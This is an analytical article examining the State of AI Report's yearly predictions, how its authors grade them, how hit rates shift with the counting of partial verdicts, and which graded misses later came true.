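# The State of AI Report's Annual Predictions and Their Graded Record

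## How the report makes and grades its predictions

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck that covers the year's AI research, companies and politics, and since 2022 it has had a separate section on safety. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started it in London in 2018. Benaich has a PhD in cancer research and runs Air Street Capital, which invests venture capital in AI companies. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and had invested in more than 60 startups by 2020. They wrote the first five editions together. Benaich writes on Air Street Press, his firm's newsletter, that Hogarth then went to lead the UK government's AI Safety Taskforce and the Air Street team produced the 2023 edition. Benaich has been the only named author since. In a *TIME* article, *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, Perrigo (2023) called the report "a popular bellwether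 for the AI industry".

Each edition ends with a list of predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. The stated reason has barely changed. The web page for the first edition, State of AI Report (2018), lists "a performance review to keep us honest" among the contents, and Benaich (2024) uses the same phrase in *State of AI Report 2024*. The State of AI Report's web page *The Calls We Got Right* gives a fuller reason, that putting a date on a claim about the next year is harder than describing the past one.

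As a venture investor, Benaich also gains from a reputation for seeing what is coming, and he has money in some of the fields he writes about. He is open about this. In the launch essay for the latest edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), he names his holdings, including the self-driving company Wayve, where he argues that robotics is close to a breakthrough. Even so, he picks the predictions, grades them and benefits if the grades look good.

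### The yearly cycle

Each year's slide deck lists predictions near the end, and the next year's deck grades them near the beginning. The 2020 edition is a useful example because its scorecard fits on one slide, the ninth of 177, with columns for the prediction, the grade and the evidence. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) grades the six predictions from 2019 as "Yes", "Sort of" or "No", and the entries show how much evidence usually accompanies a grade.

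The State of AI Report predicted that new companies in natural language processing (software that works with human language) would raise $100 million in twelve months. It graded this prediction "Yes" and listed eleven companies with the sums they had raised, the largest being $200 million for Gong.io. It also gave a "Yes" to the prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, since Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles, Cruise 831,000 and Baidu 108,000. A prediction with two parts, that Google would have a major quantum computing breakthrough and that five new startups would form around quantum machine learning, got a "Sort of". Google had its breakthrough, but the report named only four companies working explicitly on quantum machine learning. The one "No" went to the prediction that a major AI company would substantially change how it governs itself,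 with "Nope, business as usual" given as the evidence.

Scorecard slides have little room, so they shorten the predictions. The page for *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) preserves the original wording of the first prediction, which was about start-ups "applying the recent breakthroughs from NLP research". The scorecard shortens this to "new natural language processing companies", a looser description. Anyone who wants to check a verdict therefore needs both the earlier deck and the later one.

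Checking the record used to mean opening two slide decks for every year. In 2026 the report's website gained a predictions index, which lists every prediction since 2018 with its verdict and a one-line reason. Readers can download the data and vote on whether the open predictions will come true. The votes are a crowd forecast and don't affect the grades. Nine predictions are currently open, all from the 2026 list. One of them, from *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), is that an autonomous AI team "beats human-led model research on equal time and compute".

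### The stated rules

The State of AI Report's accuracy page sets out the rules for its predictions. Each one should be checkable within about a year, meaning it has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The following year's edition grades it and gives a short justification. The report never edits the original wording after publication or quietly revises a verdict.

Predictions keep their original wording because, a year later, it is tempting to remember a specific prediction as a more general one, which is much easier to get right. If somebody predicts that a company will raise $100 million and it raises $60 million, the prediction is wrong, even if they later remember it as saying only that funding would grow.

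There are three verdicts:

- A **hit** means that what the authors predicted happened, conditions included.
- A **partial** means that the prediction pointed the right way but failed a specific condition. The accuracy page gives three ways this can happen: the event came but its size was wrong, the trend was real but a different company or group drove it, or a number got close to the threshold without reaching it.
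- A **miss** is everything else.

Older decks print these as "Yes", "Sort of" (or a "~") and "No".

The authors grade the predictions themselves. The 2020 deck acknowledges nine outside reviewers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but the accuracy page names only the authors as graders and describes no outside panel or appeal process. The authors concede there that grading takes judgment and that readers should treat partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". They give a reason for every verdict so that anyone who thinks they were generous can dispute it.

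Records from the time make it possible to partly check whether the report has kept its rule against revising verdicts. The 2020 deck gave the 2019 list four hits, one partial and one miss, and the report's website has the same numbers today. *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), a question opened that November on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at five on the day the 2021 edition appeared, and the report's website still shows five hits for the 2020 list. Perrigo wrote in October 2023 that five of the nine predictions in the 2022 list had turned out to be accurate, and that count is also unchanged.

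These checks are reassuring, but two of the three cover only the number of hits, so they wouldn't detect one verdict being raised and another lowered. The wording of the predictions is less consistent. For instance, Perrigo's article quotes a prediction about the EU's AI Act that is missing from the website's version of the 2023 list. The 2022 edition also regraded some old misses, which may be within the rule because it was done openly, but it means that a verdict may not be final.

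### The record so far

The table gives the published verdicts for each list and the number of days between its publication and grading. The strict hit rate is hits divided by all graded predictions. The half-credit rate also counts each partial as half a hit, and the website's yearly table lists this rate as "accuracy".

| List | Published | Days until grading | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
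|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June 2018 | 364 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 28 June 2019 | 461 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 1 October 2020 | 376 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 12 October 2021 | 364 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 11 October 2022 | 366 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 12 October 2023 | 364 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 October 2024 | 364 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
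| 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 364 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | | | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Each list has only six to ten predictions, so the yearly percentages vary a lot, and a difference between one year and the next is weak evidence of a change in accuracy. In the 2019 list, each prediction counts for 17 percentage points. If the State of AI Report had graded the quantum computing prediction as a miss, the half-credit rate for that list would have been 67% instead of 75%.

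### Three ways of counting

The report's success rate also depends on how much credit a partial gets. Of the ten predictions in the 2023 list, five were hits, three were misses and two were partials. The hits included predictions that the US Federal Trade Commission or the UK's Competition and Markets Authority would investigate the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. One of the misses was a prediction that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model.

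The same verdicts can produce scores 20 percentage points apart, depending on how partials are counted. The list's score is 5 out of 10 (50%) if only hits count, 6 out of 10 (60%) if each partial counts as half a point, and 7 out of 10 (70%) if partials count as hits.

The same thing happened on the website with the whole record. By July 2026 the report had graded 59 predictions, from the lists of 2018 to 2024, with 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. Different pages gave the success rate as 53%, 59% or 66%. All three are correct:

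- Hits only: 31 / 59 = 53%
- Partials worth half: (31 + 4) / 59 = 59%
- Partials worth as much as hits: (31 + 8) / 59 = 66%

The predictions index showed a score of 66% "with partial credit". Benaich's *Full Reference for LLMs*, a summary of the website written for language models, used the same label for 59%. A reader who saw only one of the two pages could not tell which method produced the figure without finding the counts and doing the division.

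The October 2026 edition added the ten verdicts on the 2025 list, bringing the total to 69. The website now gives 48% for hits alone and 57% with half credit, and its accuracy page labels each figure. The July figures are still on that page, so a quoted percentage could be based on either total. The website's current summary omits the most generous figure, which would be 46 out of 69, or 67%.

Adding the 2025 list lowered the strict rate by about five points but slightly raised the most generous rate, because half of that list's predictions were graded as partials. These account for five of the thirteen partials in the report's history. The 2025 list scored 20% on the strict count, easily the lowest of the eight lists, but 70% if partials count as hits, the same as the 2023 and 2024 lists.

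The way the predictions are written may be part of the explanation. Benaich (2025) points out in *State of AI Report 2025* that some joined a technical change to a market, political or institutional consequence. For example, a prediction about AI agents that shop for people set one condition for a retailer's share of sales and another for advertising spending. A prediction with two conditions is harder to get entirely right than one with a single condition, and it gives the authors more chances to award a partial grade.

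The strict rate is the best one for most purposes because it doesn't depend on whether a disappointing result is graded a partial or a miss. That decision is probably where a self-grader can most easily be lenient. The strict rate still depends on the authors being strict about what counts as a hit.

### How long each list had

A forecast window is the time between a prediction's publication and its grading. For seven of the eight lists, the window was about a year, and never more than a year and eleven days. The 2019 predictions had about fifteen months, because the first two editions came out in June but the third didn't appear until 1 October 2020.

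The three extra months make it more likely that a breakthrough happens or a funding total passes its threshold, but they also make a prediction that something won't happen more likely to fail. Some predictions had their own deadlines. The self-driving one covered the calendar year 2019, which was almost half over when the authors published it. The one about language companies specified twelve months, but the scorecard gives no dates for its eleven funding totals, so a reader can't tell from the slide which of them fell inside that period. The 2019 list has the highest half-credit rate, at 75%, but with only six predictions it is hard to say whether the longer window contributed.

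A fixed October grading date causes a different problem in US election years. The 2023 report predicted that authorities would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse during the 2024 US election. The next edition came out on 10 October 2024, 26 days before the vote. An investigation could have started during the campaign, but one that started on or after election day would have been too late to be graded.

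Two years later the same thing happened, again 26 days before an election. The 2025 list predicted that local opposition to data centers would sweep the US and sway certain elections in 2026. When the authors graded the prediction on 8 October 2026, the opposition had become a campaign issue and critics of data centers had won primaries. They gave it a partial because the opposition's effect on the November elections was not yet known. This doesn't quite fit their own definition of a partial, which requires a condition to have failed.

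## Do the verdicts match the wording?

The verdict on the data center prediction is one of several that fit awkwardly with the report's own rules. A reader can find the others by comparing each prediction's exact wording with the reasons on the website's scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, and the often fuller reasons in the slide decks. Many verdicts hold up well, but at least eight of the 33 hits look too generous, and a couple of other verdicts look too harsh.

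### A hit that holds up

The 2024 State of AI Report predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. In January 2025, about three months after the prediction, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone can download and use under a permissive license. The State of AI Report graded the prediction a hit because R1 scored higher than o1 on AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified.

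*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported scores for R1 and o1 on ten benchmarks, and each model led on five. Scores are out of 100, except for Codeforces, which uses a rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition math | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 49.2 | 48.9 |
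| LiveCodeBench | Coding problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's lead is less than one point on each of the three cited tests, and Guo and colleagues themselves call the math results "on par". They took o1's scores from official reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so gaps this small could come from differences in how the two companies ran the tests. o1's biggest lead was 17 points on SimpleQA, which tests memory more than reasoning, but it also led by four points on GPQA Diamond.

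Even so, the prediction came true as worded. It required a lead on a range of reasoning benchmarks, not all or most of them, and R1 was ahead on math, reading and some coding tests. R1 also beat a December 2024 version of o1, which was newer than the preview OpenAI was selling at the time of the prediction.

Another solid hit from the same list is the prediction that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist". According to the State of AI Report, a system from Sakana AI produced a paper that passed the review threshold of a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference. Sakana then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand, but the prediction only required acceptance.

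### Close, but graded as hits

Benaich (2023) writes in *State of AI Report 2023* that grading partly correct predictions separately prevents "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". Several predictions graded as hits appear to have been rounded up in this way.

The State of AI Report 2021 predicted that small models combining two designs, transformers and convolutional networks, would match the best accuracy on ImageNet "with 10x fewer parameters". ImageNet is a standard test of image recognition, and parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The best model at the time, CoAtNet-7, had an accuracy of 90.88% and 2.44 billion parameters. For the prediction to come true, a model combining the two designs would have to match that accuracy with about 244 million parameters.

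The evidence for the hit was a model called MaxViT. Google's *A Multi-Axis Approach for Vision Transformer and MLP Models* (2022) reports 89.5% accuracy for it with 475 million parameters. MaxViT fails both conditions because it was more than a percentage point less accurate than CoAtNet-7 and only about five times smaller. Hogarth and Benaich wrote in the 2022 deck that it "almost matched" CoAtNet-7, wording that is close to their definition of a partial.

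A model had also nearly matched CoAtNet-7 before they made the prediction. *CoAtNet* (2021), published four months earlier, reports that a smaller model from the same family reached 89.11% with 275 million parameters. MaxViT scored about 0.4 points higher, with 200 million more parameters.

The same list predicted that transformers would replace recurrent networks, an older design, for learning "world models". A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment such as a game, so that an AI agent can practice on those predictions instead of in the real game. According to the list, agents that learn this way, through trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning), would "surpass human performance in large and rich game environments". The State of AI Report graded this a hit because of two systems, Gato and IRIS.

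DeepMind's Gato is poor evidence. Hogarth and Benaich acknowledged in the deck that it "is not trained with RL", but the shorter explanation on the website omits this. They also mistakenly wrote that Gato predicts the next state of its environment. Reed, Żołna and colleagues explain in *A Generalist Agent* (2022) that they trained it to predict text and actions, not images or other non-text observations. Gato did at least as well as the average human on 23 Atari games, but it learned by imitating other agents, not by practicing in a world model.

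IRIS is much closer to the prediction. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, trained a transformer to simulate Atari games and then trained an agent inside the simulation. After the equivalent of two hours of real play per game, IRIS beat humans on 10 of 26 games. Its mean score was 1.046, where 1 is the human level, but a few games pulled the mean up, and its median was below 0.3. In Boxing it scored nearly six times as much as a human, while in Seaquest it scored 661 points against a human's 42,055. Atari games are also much simpler than the "large and rich" environments in the prediction, so a grade of "partial" would be fairer.

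In a similar case, the State of AI Report 2022 predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times more data than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The 2023 report graded this a hit because GPT-4 had reportedly used 13 trillion, although it added "We don't know for sure". Even if that figure is right, it is only 9.3 times Chinchilla's.

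An older prediction was graded a hit even though it got the cause wrong. The 2018 list predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work openly "due to geopolitical concerns". As evidence, the State of AI Report cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that had decided to keep its research private by default, and OpenAI, which had held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model. But neither organization's reason was really geopolitical. OpenAI said it was worried that people would misuse GPT-2, for example to write fake news, and the institute feared that its results might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

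Some evidence deserves the benefit of the doubt even when it doesn't quite match a prediction's wording. The 2022 list predicted that generative audio tools would attract more than 100,000 developers. As evidence, the State of AI Report cited ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai, which each claimed over a million users. Users aren't necessarily developers, but if the two companies had two million users between them, only one in twenty would have to be a developer to reach 100,000.

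### Evidence from before the prediction

The 2023 list predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. The 2024 State of AI Report graded this a hit because "this had already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve", but gave no chart position for the song. The song came out in April 2023, six months before the prediction, so it couldn't have made the prediction come true, however high it charted.

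The State of AI Report also mentioned an AI-generated song that reached number 27 in Germany. That is the wrong chart and well outside the top ten, but it is a smaller version of what the report predicted, so its rules would allow a partial verdict.

The same problem affects a hit from the 2024 list, the prediction that an app or website "created solely by someone with no coding ability" would go viral. The evidence was Formula Bot, a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its founder, David Bressler, built it with Bubble, a service for making apps without writing code.

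Formula Bot went viral long before October 2024. Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, dates Formula Bot's launch to mid-2022, when two Reddit posts brought in 100,000 visitors. In another interview on Indie Hackers, Bressler said he built a first version in July and officially launched in September. Popolizio's *900K Users As A Bootstrapped Solopreneur* also gives September 2022. Bubble (2025) places these events in 2023, which is still at least nine months before the prediction.

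Whether Bressler made it "solely" without code is also debatable. He told No Code MBA that the main application didn't contain a line of code, but that the spreadsheet add-ons were all code, none of which he had touched. Another app may well have met the conditions in 2025, but the State of AI Report didn't name one, so the published evidence doesn't support a hit or even a partial.

### A prediction whose wording changed

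The tenth prediction in the 2023 deck is that a large AI company such as OpenAI "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company". Inference means running a trained model. The scorecard in the 2024 deck has "acquires or builds" instead of "acquires", and the authors graded the prediction a hit.

Their explanation doesn't mention an acquisition. They wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly raising huge sums to do this, and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "continue to build and improve" their own chips. The word "continue" implies that those companies were already building chips before the prediction, so the broader version required nothing new to happen. The prediction as originally worded was a miss.

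The website keeps the broader wording but adds a note that the 2024 deck changed it. Disclosing the change is better than hiding it, but the State of AI Report still graded an edited version, which breaks its own rule.

### Verdicts that look too harsh

Not all the grading mistakes favor the report. The 2023 list predicted that financial institutions would launch "GPU debt funds", so that AI companies could borrow money for computing instead of selling shares to venture capitalists. GPUs are the chips that most AI models run on. In October 2024, the State of AI Report graded this a miss, saying it had yet to see anyone "go down the debt route".

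But companies were already borrowing against GPUs. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, announced a $2.3 billion loan backed by its chips in August 2023 and another of $7.5 billion in May 2024, seven months after the prediction. The investment firm Blackstone was among the lenders. The second loan isn't a perfect match, because lending to one company is different from launching a fund for GPU debt, so a partial grade seems about right.

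The State of AI Report also graded itself harshly on a 2022 prediction that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an organization working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It gave the prediction a partial because NVIDIA had invested in several such companies, including Cohere, Inflection AI and Adept, "instead of one relationship". The prediction required only one relationship, so this looks like a hit.

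### Predictions with two conditions

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the 2025 list, with its joined conditions, earned so many partials. Suppose that a prediction has two independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of coming true:

- Both come true: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- Exactly one comes true: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%
- Neither comes true: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

The most likely result is that one condition comes true and the other doesn't, even though each was more likely than not.

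In two-part predictions, the second condition often depends on the first and is much harder to meet. The 2025 list predicted that Donald Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order in December 2025 that used lawsuits and funding pressure against those laws. For the whole prediction to come true, somebody would have had to challenge the order and win at the Supreme Court within about ten months. The State of AI Report found no such ruling and graded the prediction a partial, which fits its rules, even though the half that didn't happen was much harder to get right.

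A prediction about films was easier to satisfy. It required a film made with significant use of AI to win major audience praise and also cause a backlash. An AI-made short called *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote at Frame Forward, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it after a backlash. The State of AI Report reasonably graded the prediction as partial, on the grounds that one public vote did not clearly amount to broad acclaim.

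The partial grade is harder to defend for the prediction that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The evidence given is that AI risks reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The State of AI Report doesn't identify an attack that triggered this or show that it was an emergency debate. The Council had already held a meeting on AI in July 2023. Without the attack and the emergency, this is a kind of event that had happened before, so a miss would be more accurate.

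### The two hits from the 2025 list

One of the 2025 predictions graded as a hit was that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", with LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The State of AI Report says the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development board in July 2026, but acknowledges that this was "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

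The hit is defensible, since the prediction required a lead on only one leaderboard. But Guo and colleagues report that in January 2025, nine months before the prediction, DeepSeek-R1 was already tied for first with o1 and a Google model on a version of Arena's overall ranking that adjusts for writing style. Going from that tie to a lead on a specialized leaderboard is modest progress.

The other hit is weaker. The State of AI Report predicted that a major AI lab would lean "back into open-sourcing frontier models to win over the current US administration". The wording requires a major lab, a return to open models and a political motive. As evidence, the report cites open models from NVIDIA and the startup Poolside, and a commitment from another startup, Reflection, to release its own. It also says that major labs supported US advocacy for open models.

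NVIDIA is a major company, but it was already releasing open models in 2024, so this wasn't a return, and a commitment isn't the same as a release. The stated reason also doesn't show that any of these companies released a model to please the administration. The trend was real, but "partial" would be a more accurate verdict.

### Who judges the evidence

The State of AI Report responds to this kind of criticism on its accuracy page, saying that it publishes its reasons, so "the evidence to disagree is on the page". This is largely true. Anyone can see that 89.53% is less than 90.88%, and few forecasters make their work so easy to check. But some problems are only visible elsewhere. For instance, the stated reason for the Formula Bot verdict doesn't include a date.

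The authors' investments are another reason to check the verdicts. The 2023 and 2024 decks both end with a declaration that the authors invest in or advise a number of companies whose work they cite, and refer readers to Air Street Capital's list of investments. The scorecard doesn't mark whether a company in the evidence is one of these companies. This matters most when the evidence is a company's own claim, such as its number of users. But most of the doubtful hits rest on large companies, academic research or a song, so ordinary leniency is a likelier explanation than favoritism toward an investment.

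### A recount

The table lists the verdicts that would change if the authors applied their own definitions more closely to the original wording.

| List | Prediction | Published verdict | Suggested verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Research institution stops publishing over geopolitics | Hit | Partial |
| 2021 | Smaller model matches CoAtNet-7 | Hit | Partial |
| 2021 | Agents with transformer world models beat humans | Hit | Partial |
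| 2022 | Model trains on ten times Chinchilla's data | Hit | Partial |
| 2022 | NVIDIA's strategic relationship | Partial | Hit |
| 2023 | AI song reaches the top charts | Hit | Partial |
| 2023 | AI company acquires an inference chip company | Hit | Miss |
| 2023 | GPU debt funds | Miss | Partial |
| 2024 | Viral app by someone who can't code | Hit | Miss |
| 2025 | Major lab returns to open models | Hit | Partial |
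| 2025 | Attack triggers a NATO or UN emergency debate | Partial | Miss |

With these changes, the record would go from 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses to 26 hits, 18 partials and 25 misses. The strict hit rate would fall from 48% to 38%, and the half-credit rate from 57% to 51%.

Some of these are judgment calls. If only the five clearest cases change (CoAtNet-7, the world models, the song, the chip company and the viral app), the strict rate is 41% and the half-credit rate is 52%. A harsher grader could also change more verdicts. For instance, the State of AI Report counted Anthropic, which sells AI models, as a dedicated alignment organization, and Shutterstock, a stock image library, as a site for user-generated content. The recount leaves both as hits.

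The most generous count, which treats partials as hits, would fall only from 67% to 64%, because most of the doubtful hits were at least close to coming true.

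## Why predictions missed, and which came true late

On its accuracy page, the State of AI Report describes what its misses have in common as "Timing, more than direction." If that is right, many of the 23 misses should have come true after they were graded. Some have, but fewer than half, and in at least one of those cases events first moved sharply away from the prediction.

### The billion-dollar training run

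The State of AI Report's 2023 list predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion "to train a single large-scale model". The report graded this a miss a year later, commenting, "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." The report now says the prediction has come true, but it doesn't name the model.

Naming one is hard, because companies rarely publish what their models cost and "cost" can mean several things. The narrowest meaning is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers usually estimate this from the number of chips, how long they ran, and either their rental price or the value they lost in that time. A wider measure adds the experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that came first. Staff are another large expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's costs and progress, found in 2024 that research staff made up 29–49%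 of the cost of developing a leading model.

Whether a company had spent more than $1 billion training a single model can depend on which spending is counted. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs for all the models it released. If experiments are included, OpenAI may well have spent more than $1 billion developing one model before the prediction was graded, though outsiders can't tell which experiments belonged to which model. Its spending on final training runs alone didn't come close. Since the prediction was about training "a single" model, counting only final runs fits better, and it was fair to grade the prediction a miss.

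Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. A second method, which adds the electricity bill to the chips' loss in value, gives the same figure. The number of hours is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on vague public statements by xAI, but it would have to be about twice as high for Grok 4 to have cost $1 billion.

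Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expected a billion-dollar training run sooner. In July 2024, three months before the grading, Shibu (2024) reported in *Entrepreneur* that Amodei had said some models then in training cost "more like a billion". In a later interview, summarized by the Marketing AI Institute, he guessed that runs would cost a few billion dollars the next year and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026.

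If Amodei was right about the models in training in 2024, the prediction came true on time. But no publicly known model from that period fits his description, and his own company's best-known models were far cheaper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that Anthropic gave him a similar figure for the next version.

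AI companies then found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to new methods of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a huge body of text. These methods worked so well that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. GPT-4.5's training run probably cost slightly less than Grok 4's. Companies also spent heavily on experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas argues that a company should be sure its algorithm is right before paying for a very large run.

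The first billion-dollar training run probably came in 2026. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* and finds that, as of July 2026, the most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That run, Grok 4's, produced a model released 28 months after GPT-4, so the cost doubled about every eight months. At that rate, one more doubling would have produced a billion-dollar run in the spring of 2026.

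No published estimate confirms that this prediction has come true, but the data cover only some models, and the largest companies can now easily afford such a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. GPT-6 is an obvious candidate, since Epoch AI had expected it to need more computing than GPT-4.5. If GPT-6 qualifies, the prediction came true between one and two years late.

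The prediction greatly overestimated how fast training costs would rise. If GPT-4's run cost about $50 million, costs had to rise twentyfold in the 19 months between GPT-4's release and the grading. The actual pace was closer to tenfold in 28 months. In June 2024, Epoch AI extended the past trend and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027.

### Other late arrivals

The table counts each delay from the day the authors graded the prediction.

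| Prediction | List | Graded a miss | Came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian chipmakers become part of the US-China trade war | 2018 | June 2019 | May 2020 | 11 months |
| A large company buys an AI chip start-up | 2021 | October 2022 | July 2024 | 1 year 9 months |
| ASML is worth $500 billion | 2021 | October 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| An AI chip start-up closes or sells for under half its value | 2022 | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 months |
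| A group spends over $1 billion training one model | 2023 | October 2024 | Probably 2026 | 1–2 years |

Of the missed predictions, the one about a trade war was most plausibly just early. In May 2020 the US government changed its export rules so that foreign chipmakers using American equipment needed a license to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, stopped taking Huawei's orders. The authors usually date the prediction's success to 2022, when chips were at the center of American export controls, which makes the prediction look further off than it was.

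The sale of Graphcore fits two predictions in the table. The 2021 list predicted "a wave of consolidation", with a large technology or chip company buying at least one of five named start-ups, including Graphcore and Groq. The 2022 list predicted that a well-known start-up would shut down or sell for less than half its most recent valuation. After both had missed, Air Street Press wrote that the consolidation "has not happened … yet". In July 2024 the Japanese technology group SoftBank bought Graphcore for about $600 million, according to press reports, compared with a valuation of about $2.8 billion in 2020. This fits the 2022 prediction very well, but the 2021 one only fairly well, because that list predicted several sales and this was one.

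The Groq deal reflects less well on the State of AI Report. In December 2025 NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder and other senior staff, reportedly for $20 billion. Groq remained an independent company, so this wasn't formally an acquisition, though it is the closest match yet to the 2023 prediction about an inference chip company. But the 2022 prediction assumed that NVIDIA's dominance would make its rivals cheap, and the reported price was almost three times Groq's valuation from three months earlier.

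The State of AI Report predicted that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, would rise in value from roughly $300 billion to $500 billion. When the authors graded the prediction a year later, ASML was worth about $165 billion. ASML did pass $500 billion in January 2026, but the prediction was wrong about direction as well as timing, since the company lost almost half its value over the period covered.

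Two other old misses have come true in a looser sense. One prediction from 2018 was the first positive trial results for a drug discovered with machine learning. Insilico's rentosertib, for a lung disease, had positive results in a small trial in late 2024, and Benaich reports that its Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, is now recruiting patients. Another prediction, from 2021, was that Anthropic would publish research good enough to make it "a third pole" of work on artificial general intelligence. Benaich now describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Anthropic reached that position more through its products than through landmark papers.

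Other predictions can't come true late. One from the 2021 list was that JAX, a programming framework for machine learning, would grow from 1% to 5% of new projects as measured by the website Papers with Code, but the website closed in 2025.

### "Better late than never"

In the 2022 deck, Hogarth and Benaich regraded six predictions from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 lists on a slide titled "Bonus! Predictions, revisited - better late than never!" They marked five as "Yes" and one as "Sort of". One of the six, that NVIDIA wouldn't complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, was already a hit. The other five had been misses.

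Today's scorecard still counts those five as misses, so the slide doesn't inflate the official record. With the new grades, the record would be 37 hits and 14 partials out of 69. That would raise the strict hit rate from 48% to 54% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 64%.

Keeping the old verdicts was the right decision, because only the trade war prediction clearly deserved its upgrade. The evidence for the others was thin:

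- **A government blocks a takeover.** The 2018 list predicted that the government of a developed country would stop an American or Chinese company from buying a leading machine learning company. The slide cites the UK blocking NVIDIA's purchase of Arm. But as State of AI Report now explains on its own website, NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, ended the deal themselves, citing regulatory challenges. Arm also designs chips and isn't really a machine learning company.
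- **A major AI company changes its governance.** The evidence is that Anthropic set itself up as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good. A new company choosing its structure is different from an existing one changing it. OpenAI's conversion of its commercial arm into the same kind of corporation, in October 2025, is a much better match.
- **Chinese and European defense start-ups raise over $100 million.** The slide cites one German company, Helsing, and dates its funding to 2022. Helsing announced the money in November 2021, a month after the authors had graded the prediction. That is very close, but the prediction was about "a wave" of start-ups and gave them twelve months.
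- **Facebook makes a breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality.** This got the "Sort of", for a software tool that, according to the slide, nobody had yet applied to either.

The slide was also selective. Of the three lists' seven misses, it omitted the two with no new developments: the drug prediction, which was still years from coming true, and one about $5 billion of European acquisitions.

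### Graded before the vote

The State of AI Report grades some predictions too soon, including both of those it graded 26 days before a US election.

The authors gave a partial to the prediction that a generative AI media company would be investigated, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." Their three grounds for a partial don't include having time left, and the time has since run out. No such investigation appears to have become public after the vote, but the explanation on the scorecard is unchanged two years later.

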